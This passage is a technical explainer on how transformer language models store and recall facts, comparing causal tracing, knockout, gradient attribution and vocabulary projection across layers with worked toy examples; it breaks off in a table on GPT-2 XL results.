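# Where transformer language models hold knowledge: the distribution of factual and cultural knowledge across MLP and attention modules by layer

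## What is inside a transformer layer, and what would it mean for it to hold knowledge?

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and computes, for every entry in its vocabulary, the probability that this entry comes next. Nearly all large language models in use today are transformers. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a good one assigns a high probability to "Seattle", even though the prompt doesn't name the city and the model has no database to look it up in. The link between the tower and the city must therefore lie in the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

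The weights belong to a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention module moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) module transforms the vector at each position separately. In many experiments, MLP modules in the early to middle layers matter most for recalling facts and cultural knowledge. Attention modules gather the parts of a name in early layers and move the answer to the position where the model makes its prediction in later layers.

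Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* that lower-to-middle feed-forward layers "often support factual associations", but caution that this does not imply a strict separation between knowledge and reasoning. The significance of the finding depends on what a layer does and what it means for a layer to "hold" a fact.

### From tokens to a prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table, the embedding, gives each token a vector: a few hundred numbers in small models, tens of thousands in large ones. From then on the model keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. Every module adds its output to it:

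h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one position after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention module, and m(l) is the output of its MLP module. In most models attention comes first, so the MLP module's input is h(l−1) + a(l), rescaled by a normalization step. After the last layer, the model scores each token in the vocabulary as a possible next token by comparing the vector at the final position with that token's output vector, then converts the scores into probabilities.

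Because layers only add to the vector, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the modules. What one module adds stays there unless a later one cancels it, so it makes sense to ask how much a single module contributed. But the modules' outputs are not independent. Changing the output of layer 5, for example, changes the input of every later layer. This dependence causes much of the difficulty in measuring contributions.

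An attention module consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from that position and earlier ones to produce a set of weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the value vectors at those positions, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. An MLP module processes each position separately, so at the token "Needle" it can use information from "Space" only after an attention module has brought it over.

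### The MLP module as a key-value memory

In its plain form an MLP module is two matrices with a simple function between them:

m = W₂ · f(W₁ · x)

The input x is a list of d numbers. W₁ has N rows, where N is typically 4d, so W₁ · x is a list of N numbers. The function f acts on each of these numbers separately. The classic choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. W₂ then brings the result back to d numbers. When N is 4d, the MLP modules contain about two-thirds of the weights in the layers.

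Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to interpret this formula. Each row of W₁ is a key, a pattern that the input may or may not match. Each column of W₂ is a value, a vector that the module adds to the stream in proportion to the match. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones in attention.) Written out, the output is a weighted sum, with kᵢ for the i-th key and vᵢ for the i-th value:

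m = f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + … + f(k_N·x) v_N

A toy module with two neurons shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream has three numbers. Earlier layers make the first number large when the text mentions the Space Needle and the second large when it mentions the Eiffel Tower. Later layers turn a positive third number into a higher score for "Seattle" and a negative one into a higher score for "Paris".

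| | Key (row of W₁) | Value (column of W₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Neuron 2 | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −2) |

At the end of "Space Needle", the input is x = (3, 1, 0). Neuron 1 computes 3 − 1 = 2. Neuron 2 computes −3 + 1 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The module therefore adds 2 × (0, 0, 2) = (0, 0, 4), and the stream becomes (3, 1, 4), which favors Seattle. At the end of "Eiffel Tower", the input is (1, 3, 0). Only neuron 2 is active, and the stream becomes (1, 3, −4).

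Geva and colleagues studied a trained 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. They sampled 160 keys and collected the 25 text fragments from the training data that best matched each one. Graduate students in language processing found at least one recurring pattern for every sampled key. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly superficial, such as fragments ending in the same word, while from layer 10 upward they were more often topics, such as television shows. Between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer were active on a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the layer's summed output favored most was not the top token of any individual value, so facts are not each stored in a separate key-value pair.

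The paper also supports the present finding less strongly than its reputation suggests. Wang and colleagues cite it for the claim that MLP modules store facts particularly in the lower-to-middle layers, but its experiment was about text patterns, and the more meaningful patterns appeared in the upper layers. The evidence for early-to-middle layers comes from later work.

Most recent models use a gated MLP module, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested in several versions. It has three matrices, known as the gate, up and down projections:

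m = W_down · ( s(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x) )

The sign ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and s is usually the Swish function, s(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), a smooth function similar to ReLU. Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the number of weights constant. The gated versions predicted missing text better than the plain one, but Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement.

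The key-value view still applies after this change, except that a neuron whose key doesn't match the input can now affect the output. Suppose the two keys of the toy example serve as gate rows, and both neurons have the up row (0.5, 0.5, 0), which yields 2 for the Space Needle input. Neuron 1 now has the coefficient s(2) × 2 = 3.52. Neuron 2, which doesn't match, has s(−2) × 2 = −0.48 instead of zero, and because its value vector points toward Paris, the negative coefficient pushes toward Seattle. Together they add 8.0 to the third number, about 1.0 of it from neuron 2. For this reason, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, object to methods that measure only how often a neuron's activation is positive.

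Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the interpretability of these neurons in current models with that of features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to break a model's activations into simpler parts. One test measures how accurately a classifier can detect a property such as sentiment from the activations. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's own neurons scored 0.876 and the autoencoder's features scored 0.879. But a model with random weights scored 0.837, so a high score on this test is poor evidence that the activations reflect anything learned in training.

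### What counts as a neuron

In a plain MLP module, a neuron is one of the N numbers between the two matrices, together with its key and its value. These numbers are natural units because the function f acts on each one separately. A single number in the residual stream is not a neuron. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that connects to it, without changing the model's behavior, so the stream's individual coordinates have no fixed meaning (the toy example used fixed meanings for convenience).

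In a gated module, each value vector has two candidate keys, one from the gate projection and one from the up projection. Yamamoto and colleagues count only the gate neurons, because the gate determines whether the value gets through.

There is no agreed definition of a neuron in an attention module. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) apply the key-value scheme to each head, with a row of the value matrix as the key and the corresponding column of the output matrix as the value. Yamamoto and colleagues instead count every coordinate of the query, key and value vectors as a neuron. A layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 MLP neurons and, on Yu and Ananiadou's definition, 4,096 attention neurons, or 27% of the layer's total. Counting queries, keys and values separately would give 12,288 attention neurons, or 53%. Any claim that some percentage of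 "all neurons" carries a kind of knowledge therefore depends on the definition used.

### Storage, recall and readout

Research on factual knowledge usually breaks a fact into a subject (Space Needle), a relation (is located in) and an attribute (Seattle). Many papers call the attribute the "object". The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the attribute. A claim that a layer "holds" the fact may be about storage, recall or readout, and each needs its own evidence.

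To claim that a model stores a fact in its weights is to claim that the association between subject and attribute lies in particular matrices, so that a suitable change to them would change the fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this by altering a single MLP matrix so that the model would, for instance, place the Space Needle in Paris. They then checked whether the new answer held up under rephrasing and whether answers about neighboring subjects stayed the same. They treated the matrix as a memory in a slightly different sense from Geva and colleagues, taking the key to be the whole list of hidden activations that a subject produces, so a fact can spread over many neurons. They also found that facts were stored directionally, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" needed separate edits.

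A model can store a text without being able to use the information in it. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li distinguish models that only reproduce their training text from models that can also answer questions about it. They found that the ability to answer questions was strongly linked to whether the training data had presented the same knowledge in augmented form.

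A module takes part in recall if its output helps to produce the answer when the model processes a given prompt. Meng and colleagues tested this with causal tracing. They garbled the subject in the prompt, restored one internal state and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. This measures the effect of activations, so a module may well be indispensable to recall even if the fact is stored in weights elsewhere.

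The weakest claim is readout, which means that someone with access to an internal state can extract the attribute from it, usually by training a small classifier, called a probe, on many such states. Meng and colleagues note that probing is dissociated from the network's behavior, so a probe may find information that the model never uses. Wang and colleagues warn that when a linear probe does no better than chance, this shows only that this particular probe, with this prompt and token position, did not recover the answer.

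A transformer can store facts in one component and use another to recall them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows this most clearly, using a one-layer transformer trained on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations each. After training, a linear map could extract each attribute directly from the subject's embedding, before any module had acted. The embedding table stored the facts, and the MLP module only selected the attribute for the given relation.

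A hand-made example shows how a module can do this without containing any facts. Suppose a building's vector starts with a code for its city and a code for its architect, say 4 and 7, followed by two flags for the relation in the prompt: (1, 0) for the city and (0, 1) for the architect. A neuron with the key (1, 0, 0, −100) outputs 4 when the prompt asks for the city. When the prompt asks for the architect, the neuron computes 4 − 100, which ReLU sets to zero. A second neuron with the key (0, 1, −100, 0) outputs 7 for the architect and zero for the city. The same two neurons work for any building. If both were set to zero, the model could no longer answer either question about any building, and an observer might easily conclude that the neurons had stored the facts.

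Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed the point by freezing the trained MLP module and writing a new set of random facts into the embeddings. Without further training, the module answered a substantial share of the new questions. In a control run, they fixed the embeddings at random values from the start, which forced the facts into the remaining weights. The model could still learn everything, but with 16 relations it needed vectors of at least 512 numbers, where 128 had been enough. The same architecture can therefore store the same facts in different places, depending on which parameters are trained.

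It is less certain that large models work this way. In five pretrained models, the same researchers could only probe, predicting the output vector of the attribute's first token from the state at the last token of the subject's name. The embedding layer already carried some signal, but the best results came from layers roughly 50% to 80% of the way through the network. This is evidence about where attributes can be read out, but it leaves open which weights they came from.

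### Layer numbers and depth

Models differ in their number of layers, so the same layer number can fall at different depths in different models. Researchers usually compare layers by relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. The first third of the layers is early (also "shallow" or "lower"), the second is middle, and the last is late (also "deep" or "upper"). Some papers number layers from 0 and others from 1, which changes a layer's relative depth by about two percentage points in a 48-layer model.

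Authors often use these words more loosely. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, Meng and colleagues found the strongest effect on recall within the subject's name at layer 15. They describe this as an "early site" in the "middle layers", though layer 15 is 31% of the way through the model, just inside the first third. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, cite the same result as evidence about early layers. Some apparent disagreements over whether facts belong to "early" or "middle" layers are therefore about terminology.

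The gap between 31% depth and the 50% to 80% where Ravfogel and colleagues' probes did best is of a different kind, because both the models and the quantities measured differ. A state contains everything the layers below it have added, so an attribute can become easier to extract in layers well above the modules that most affect recall.

Raw layer numbers can also make comparisons between models uneven, because the same range covers a different share of each model. To study the role of early layers, Choe and colleagues blocked the effect of modules in layers 0 to 15 in each of their four main models. Those layers are the first third of GPT-2 XL, more than half of the 28-layer Qwen model, and all of the 16-layer Llama model.

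## How is the contribution of one module measured?

Because modules depend on one another, researchers cannot read one module's contribution directly from the residual stream. Instead, they intervene in a running model and measure how its answer changes, estimate that change from gradients, or only observe which parts are active. These methods can give very different results for the same module.

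An invented fact makes the differences easy to see. Suppose a model has learned that the fictional Quill Bridge is in Oslo, and it receives the prompt "The Quill Bridge is in the city of". Let z be the log-odds of "Oslo", so that its probability is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The MLP modules in layers 10 and 14 each add 4 to z at the token "Bridge", the last subject token, as long as the name reaches them intact. Attention in later layers carries their outputs to the last position. Everything else in the model contributes −2, so normally z = 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 and P = 0.998.

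### Causal tracing

The procedure that Meng and colleagues used needs three kinds of run. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher records every internal state. In the corrupted run, random noise in the embeddings of the subject's tokens garbles the name. In the restored run the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites one internal state with its clean value and lets the model compute everything after it as usual. Two differences summarize the result:

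total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(corrupted, one state restored) − P(corrupted)

When the subject's name is garbled, neither module in the example adds anything, so z = −2 and P = 0.119, and the total effect is 0.88. Restoring the layer-10 module's output raises z to 2 and P to 0.881, so the module's indirect effect is 0.76. Causal tracing therefore tests whether restoring one clean state is enough to recover the answer when the name is garbled.

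The measured effects depend on the amount of noise. Meng and colleagues set it to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings and repeated each prompt with ten noise samples. Over 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. This drop of about 18.6 percentage points is the total effect, the amount there is to recover. When they cut the noise to a third, the total effect became very small and the indirect effects were hard to make out. An indirect effect of 6 points is therefore hard to interpret without the total effect from the same experiment.

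Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect in GPT-2 XL, so Meng and colleagues restored ten consecutive modules of one kind at a time, or about a fifth of the model's 48 layers. Each window ran from four layers below a given layer to five above it, and they plotted the result at that layer.

Measuring modules in windows can produce a peak in the plot even when the effect is spread evenly across layers. Suppose each MLP module in layers 11 to 20 has an indirect effect of 0.03, all other modules have none, and the effects add up. The window plotted at layer 15 covers all ten modules and has an effect of 0.30. The window plotted at layer 10 covers layers 6 to 15 and has an effect of 0.15, and the one at layer 5 has none. The plot therefore peaks at layer 15, even though that layer contributes no more than the other nine. If the module in layer 15 had the whole effect of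 0.30, the plot would have a flat top instead, because all ten windows that include layer 15 would have an effect of 0.30.

Real effects rarely add up this neatly. Still, since single modules did so little, the peak that Meng and colleagues plotted for MLP modules at layer 17 is better read as the combined effect of layers 13 to 22.

Averaging over facts further obscures where the effect peaks. Choosing the best run of ten consecutive MLP modules for each prompt nearly restored the original prediction, to 23.6% on average, while the best fixed location for all prompts reached only 15.0%. Part of this gap is due to chance, since picking the best of many runs favors high scores, but part presumably reflects facts that peak in different places.

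### Severing

A restored state can have a large effect without containing the answer. If the researcher restores the vector at "Bridge" after layer 5, both MLP modules receive a readable name and P returns to 0.998, although no layer up to that point has added anything about Oslo.

To separate the two cases, Meng and colleagues recorded what the MLP modules at that token produced in the corrupted run. They then restored a state as before, but held the later MLP modules at those recorded values, so that they could not respond to the restored state:

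severed effect = P(corrupted, state restored, later MLP outputs held at corrupted values) − P(corrupted)

| State restored at "Bridge" | Indirect effect | Severed effect |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 5 | 0.88 | 0 |
| After layer 12 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| After layer 14 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The gap between the columns is the part of the effect that depends on MLP modules above the restored layer. After layer 12, the vector already contains one module's output, so most of the effect remains. After layer 14, it contains both modules' outputs, so severing changes nothing. As a control, Meng and colleagues repeated the comparison with the attention modules severed. A single comparison can show that an effect needs some later MLP module at that token, but not which one.

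### Knockout of modules and attention links

Knockout works in the opposite direction from causal tracing. It starts from the clean run and takes something away:

knockout effect = P(clean) − P(clean, module output set to zero)

Removing the layer-10 module lowers z from 6 to 2 and P from 0.998 to 0.881. This is a knockout effect of 0.12, while the same module's indirect effect is 0.76. The layer-14 module also has a knockout effect of 0.12, but knocking out both lowers P by 0.88. Each single knockout has a small effect because the other module is nearly enough to produce the answer.

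Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied knockout to GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They set either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at the last subject token to zero over ten consecutive layers. They measured the damage by counting the subject-related words they could still read from the vector at that token using projection, a method described below.

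The same researchers also cut attention links by setting a head's score for a position to −∞, which makes the corresponding attention weight zero. If the last position in the example can no longer read from "Bridge" in the layers where it would pick up the city, then z = −2 and P drops by 0.88. As a side effect, the head reads more strongly from the other positions, because the remaining weights still have to sum to one. For example, if a head has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, cutting the first link changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

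Blocking attention between two positions in only one layer may miss information that passes between them in a neighboring layer. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked it across nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They acknowledge that information can still pass between the positions in layers below the blocked ones. A large drop in the probability of the model's prediction is good evidence that the blocked connection matters, but a small drop may only mean that the information took another route.

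Setting a module's output to zero can also distort the measurement. If the module adds much the same vector on every input, later layers may have come to depend on that vector, and a knockout removes it along with anything specific to the fact. Some researchers therefore substitute the module's average output, or its output on a counterfactual prompt, which is a similar prompt with a different answer, such as one about a bridge in Rome.

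### Activation times gradient

Knocking out neurons one by one is slow. BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, has 36,864 MLP neurons, and each would need its own run for every prompt. Gradients give an estimate of every neuron's effect at once. After a normal run, a single backward pass computes how quickly P would change with each neuron's activation a.

The estimate comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats P as a straight line between the actual activation and zero:

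P(0) ≈ P(a) + (0 − a) · ∂P/∂a

P(a) − P(0) ≈ a · ∂P/∂a

The left side of the second line is the knockout effect, and the right side is the activation times the gradient. Replacing a with a − a′ in this product estimates the effect of swapping in the activation a′ from a counterfactual prompt, a method known as attribution patching.

The linear approximation is inaccurate where the curve bends. If the layer-10 module is a single neuron that adds its activation of 4 to z, the gradient of P is P(1 − P) = 0.0025, and the score is 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01, about a twelfth of the true knockout effect of 0.12. The neuron is saturated, meaning that at z = 6 the probability is so close to one that a small change in the activation barely affects it, although removing the activation lowers it noticeably. The problem is worse for facts to which the model assigns a higher probability. Many researchers therefore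 use scores such as z instead of probabilities, but attention weights inside the model can saturate in the same way.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used attribution patching on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They ran 46 tasks on pairs of prompts such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest scores on each task. Because the score only approximates a causal effect, they tested the selected neurons by replacing their activations with those from the other prompt in each pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and 2.5% on tasks from other domains. Replacing the activations with zeros or average values gave similar results. This test confirms that the selected neurons matter, but it cannot identify important neurons that the score missed.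 Saturated neurons are the most likely to be missed.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by measuring the slope at many points between zero and the actual activation. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, defined the attribution score of a neuron in BERT-base as

score = a · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αa)/∂a dα ≈ (a/20) · Σ ∂P(ka/20)/∂a, for k = 1 to 20

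where P(αa) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has a fraction α of its normal activation. For the layer-10 module, the integral is 0.117 and the twenty-step sum is 0.107. The integral matches the knockout effect exactly, as it must, since adding up all the small changes in P along the way gives the total change. Computing it for one neuron at a time is therefore more work than setting that neuron to zero.

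Moving many neurons along the path together reduces computation because each backward pass computes gradients for all of them, but it also changes the result. If both modules in the example rise from zero to 4 at the same rate, the total effect of 0.88 is split evenly, and each scores 0.44. Two studies that both report "integrated gradients" may therefore be measuring different things.

Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score on a prompt, then discarded those that passed this cutoff for few rewordings of the same fact. They adjusted the second cutoff until an average of two to five neurons remained. Their average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact therefore depends on the chosen cutoff and is not a count of the neurons BERT uses for a fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29.03% of its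 original value.

### How often a neuron fires

Searches for neurons specific to a language or culture often use a cheaper criterion. Let p₁, …, p_n be the shares of texts in each of n languages on which a neuron has a positive activation. After dividing each share by their sum to get q₁, …, q_n, the entropy is

H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + … + q_n ln q_n)

A neuron that fires equally often in all n languages has the maximum entropy, ln n, while one that fires in only one language has an entropy of zero. Researchers select the neurons with the lowest entropy. For example, a neuron that fires on 30% of Japanese texts and 2% of texts in each of three other languages has an entropy of 0.63, against a maximum of 1.39. A neuron that fires on 3% of the Japanese texts and 0.2% of the texts in each other language has the same entropy, so the method also needs a rule to exclude neurons that almost never fire.

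The larger problem is that how often a neuron fires doesn't measure how much it contributes. A neuron that responds to the word "Tokyo" will look specific to Japan whether or not it helps the model answer questions about Japan. A neuron that fires on every text will have maximum entropy, and so look unspecific, even if it fires ten times as strongly on Japanese texts.

Dai and colleagues ran a related comparison, using the strength of activation instead of its frequency. They selected one set of neurons by activation alone and another by integrated gradients, and otherwise followed the same steps for both. Setting the neurons chosen by activation to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by only 1.47%, against 29.03% for those chosen by integrated gradients. Many of the neurons chosen by activation were active all the time, and the group was about equally active on texts that stated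 the fact (2.47) and on random texts (2.24).

### Projection onto the vocabulary

A researcher can turn a vector from a middle layer into word probabilities by multiplying it with the output matrix E, just as the model does with its final vector. This technique is known as the logit lens:

p(l) = softmax(E · h(l))

When Geva and colleagues applied this to the last token of "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". To score such lists, they collected words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and dropped the common ones. They call the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that appear among the remaining words the attributes rate.

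Projection also works on the output of a single module. Geva and colleagues recorded an "extraction event" whenever the top token of a module's output at the last position matched the model's final prediction. This links a module to a specific answer, but it doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without that module.

The output matrix is trained on the last layer's output, so projections from early layers are only approximate. An attributes rate that rises with depth may therefore be partly due to the projections becoming more accurate. Geva and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the rate was low at the embeddings and kept rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

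Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (*NEAT*, 2025) combined projection with knockout. They set one MLP neuron of GPT-2 Large to zero, projected the layer's output with and without that neuron, and added up the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of a chosen set of words. Because the projection skips all later layers, the measure misses any neuron that works by activating neurons in those layers. The absolute values also hide whether a neuron made the words more or less likely. For hate speech, they tested the ten selected neurons on just ten sentences.

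### Removing whole layers

The coarsest intervention is to skip a layer entirely, so that h(l) = h(l−1), and measure the loss of accuracy on a set of questions. In the example, skipping layer 10 has the same effect as knocking out its MLP module, provided the layer's attention module contributes nothing to this fact. In a real model, skipping a layer removes the outputs of both modules, so their contributions are hard to separate.

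The layers above also receive a vector unlike those in training, so some of the damage may be unrelated to missing knowledge. A small loss is also ambiguous, because neighboring layers may partly compensate for one another. Meng and colleagues cite evidence for this from earlier work on BERT, in which changing the order of the layers made little difference to the model's behavior.

### Necessity, sufficiency and self-repair

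Much of the disagreement between these methods comes from the different kinds of evidence they provide. Restoring a state in a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient when the rest of the prompt is intact, while removing it from a clean run tests whether it is necessary.

| Method | Result for the layer-10 module | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 0.76 | Sufficiency |
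| Severing | Not applicable to one module | Necessity of a path through later modules |
| Knockout | 0.12 | Necessity |
| Activation times gradient | 0.01 | Estimate of necessity |
| Integrated gradients, one module scaled | 0.12 | Necessity |
| Integrated gradients, both scaled together | 0.44 | Share of a joint effect |
| Layer removal | 0.12 | Necessity of the whole layer |
| Firing frequency | No causal result | Correlation |
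| Projection | No causal result | Correlation |

Necessity can also exceed sufficiency. Suppose the rest of the model contributes −6 instead of −2, so that the model needs both modules to reach the answer. The clean probability is then 0.881 and the corrupted probability is 0.002. Restoring the layer-10 module raises P by 0.12, whereas knocking it out lowers P by 0.76. The two methods' results have swapped, although the module's own contribution hasn't changed.

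Knockout has a further weakness called self-repair, in which other components change their behavior to make up for the missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that disabling one attention layer led another to compensate.

In self-repair, a later module increases its contribution when an earlier one is knocked out, whereas a redundant module contributes the same amount either way. In the original example, the layer-14 module adds 4 whether or not layer 10 is working. Suppose instead that it adds 7 when layer 10 is knocked out. The knockout then leaves z = 5 and P = 0.993, and the measured effect shrinks from 0.12 to 0.004. A researcher who looked only at the answer would conclude that layer 10 hardly matters. One remedy is to hold the later modules at their clean values during the knockout, which brings the effect back to 0.12. Another is to knock out modules in groups,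 but a 48-layer model has 96 modules and thus about 8 × 10²⁸ possible groups.

### Comparisons of attribution methods

Whether a pattern appears can depend on the method. When Meng and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the same prompts as causal tracing, the maps were scattered and highlighted neither the last subject token nor the MLP modules in the middle layers. They concluded that causal tracing was more informative. But their evidence was a visual comparison of a few examples, and they plotted only the size of the integrated gradient, which doesn't show whether a state made the answer more or less likely.

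Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, compared many methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tests for finding the components behind a behavior. Each method ranks a model's components, and the test then keeps the top k and replaces the activations of all others with those from a counterfactual prompt. Let D(k) be the score of the right answer minus the score of the counterfactual prompt's answer. The result is then put on a scale where 0 means that all components have been replaced and 1 means the intact model:

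faithfulness(k) = (D(k) − D(none)) / (D(all) − D(none))

The main metric, CPR, is the area under this curve as the share of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. It can exceed 1, because leaving out components that work against the right answer can push D above its normal value. It gives most weight to large sets, because half the range lies between 50% and 100%. A ranking whose curve stays at 0 until all components are included still scores about 0.25, the area under the final rise from 0 to 1.

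On four arithmetic tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the CPR scores were as follows.

| Components ranked | Method | Addition | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP modules | Activation times gradient | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| | Integrated gradients | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| | Random order | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Single MLP neurons | Activation times gradient | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.60 | 1.11 |
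| | Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| | Random order | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

For heads and whole modules, activation times gradient did worse than a random order. A score below 0.25 is possible only if faithfulness was negative for some values of k, meaning that keeping the chosen components shifted the output further toward the wrong answer than replacing every component did. But on four grammar tasks, the same method scored between 1.10 and 1.26, close to the scores for integrated gradients.

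For single neurons, the two methods look equally good on CPR, but Arora and colleagues also report compactness, a metric that gives more weight to small sets. It measures how often the right answer beats the counterfactual one, averaged over a logarithmic scale of k. On the arithmetic tasks, activation times gradient scored 0.27 to 0.38 and integrated gradients scored 0.49 to 0.55. Activation times gradient therefore finds useful neurons but is worse at ranking the most important ones first, a drawback for studies that select only the top fraction of a percent.

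The score of integrated gradients also depends on the number of steps. Its average over the benchmark's 12 combinations of task and model was 0.82 with five steps, 1.30 with ten and 1.29 with thirty.

Direct interventions on one component at a time were not a reliable standard either. In the Llama model, ranking components by the effect of corrupting each one in a clean run scored 1.21 on addition and 1.20 on subtraction. Ranking them by the effect of restoring each one in a corrupted run scored 0.25 on both tasks, no better than an ordering that achieves nothing. This result is consistent with an answer needing several components at once, and it matches what Meng and colleagues saw when they restored single modules in GPT-2 XL.

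Matryoshka attribution, the paper's new method, learns its ranking of components. At each training step it draws a random k, softly replaces the activations of all components outside the current top k, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. It averaged 2.06 on the 12 combinations, well ahead of the other methods. Part of this lead is expected because the training objective closely resembles the test. For arithmetic, the standard version's single-neuron rankings were no more compact than those from integrated gradients. When Arora and colleagues used zeros as replacement values, the order of the other methods also changed, and gradient methods that had done well with counterfactual activations lost much of their advantage.

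The benchmark covers arithmetic, tracking names in a sentence and multiple-choice questions, including some on school science. It doesn't test recalling an attribute from a subject and a relation, so the scores may not apply to that task. When Arora and colleagues compared the rankings component by component, the weaker gradient methods gave rankings that agreed with Matryoshka attribution's for attention heads but not for MLP modules. A layer-by-layer profile that scores whole modules by activation times gradient may therefore be least accurate for MLP modules.

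## At what depth are facts recalled?

Early studies associated factual knowledge with a model's upper layers, but since 2022 most experiments have pointed to MLP modules in the early to middle layers. These results mostly concern different positions in the text, which makes them easier to reconcile. The early studies examined the position where the model produces its next word, while the newer experiments examined the subject's name, which often appears several words earlier.

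### The first results favored upper layers

In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues annotated in 2020, topics outnumbered superficial patterns only from layer 10 upward. The value vectors showed a similar divide. The researchers projected each one onto the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the token that followed the training fragment that best matched its key. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the agreement rate rose quickly to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses. Of the 100 values with the most confident projections, 97 were in layers 11 to 16.

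This test only finds values that help predict the next word. After "The Space Needle", the next word is probably "is", so a module that added "Seattle" to the vector at "Needle" would count as a failure. Projection is also least reliable in the lower layers, which the researchers suggest may explain the near-zero agreement there. That result is therefore weak evidence that the lower layers hold no facts.

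Dai and colleagues put 27,738 facts, covering 34 relations, into about nine templates each, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and had BERT fill in the blank. They computed attribution scores only for the MLP neurons at the blank. Most of the knowledge neurons they found this way were in the topmost layers of BERT-base, which has 12 layers. For Ireland's capital, there was one in layer 9 and one in layer 10.

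Zeroing these neurons cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. The knowledge neurons clearly influence the answer, then, but two further results suggest that they do something narrower than store what the model knows about a subject:

- Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, out of about four each, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Some of these neurons probably express the relation, or the type of answer it calls for.
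- The neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on web texts that named both subject and attribute, with the attribute blanked out. On texts that named only the subject, with a random word blanked out, the average was 0.019. The presence of the name was not enough to activate them.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the embedding of the old attribute from these neurons' value vectors and adding eight times the embedding of the new one. The new attribute became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and never did when they altered random neurons.

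*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a contrary result from the last MLP module of a small language model. Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points, and several of the same neurons ranked near the top for almost every prompt. The experiment covered only 20 prompts and removed about five times as many neurons per fact as Dai and colleagues did. Still, the result suggests that a high score in a late layer does not prove that a neuron contains the fact.

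### An early site at the end of the subject's name

Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to every token position in the prompt, so they could find effects far from the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the total effect was 18.6 percentage points. The table shows the share of this effect they recovered at each of the two places where restoration worked best. The shares don't add up to 100% because the effects overlap.

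| What they restored | Token | Layer at the peak | Indirect effect (points) | Share of total effect |
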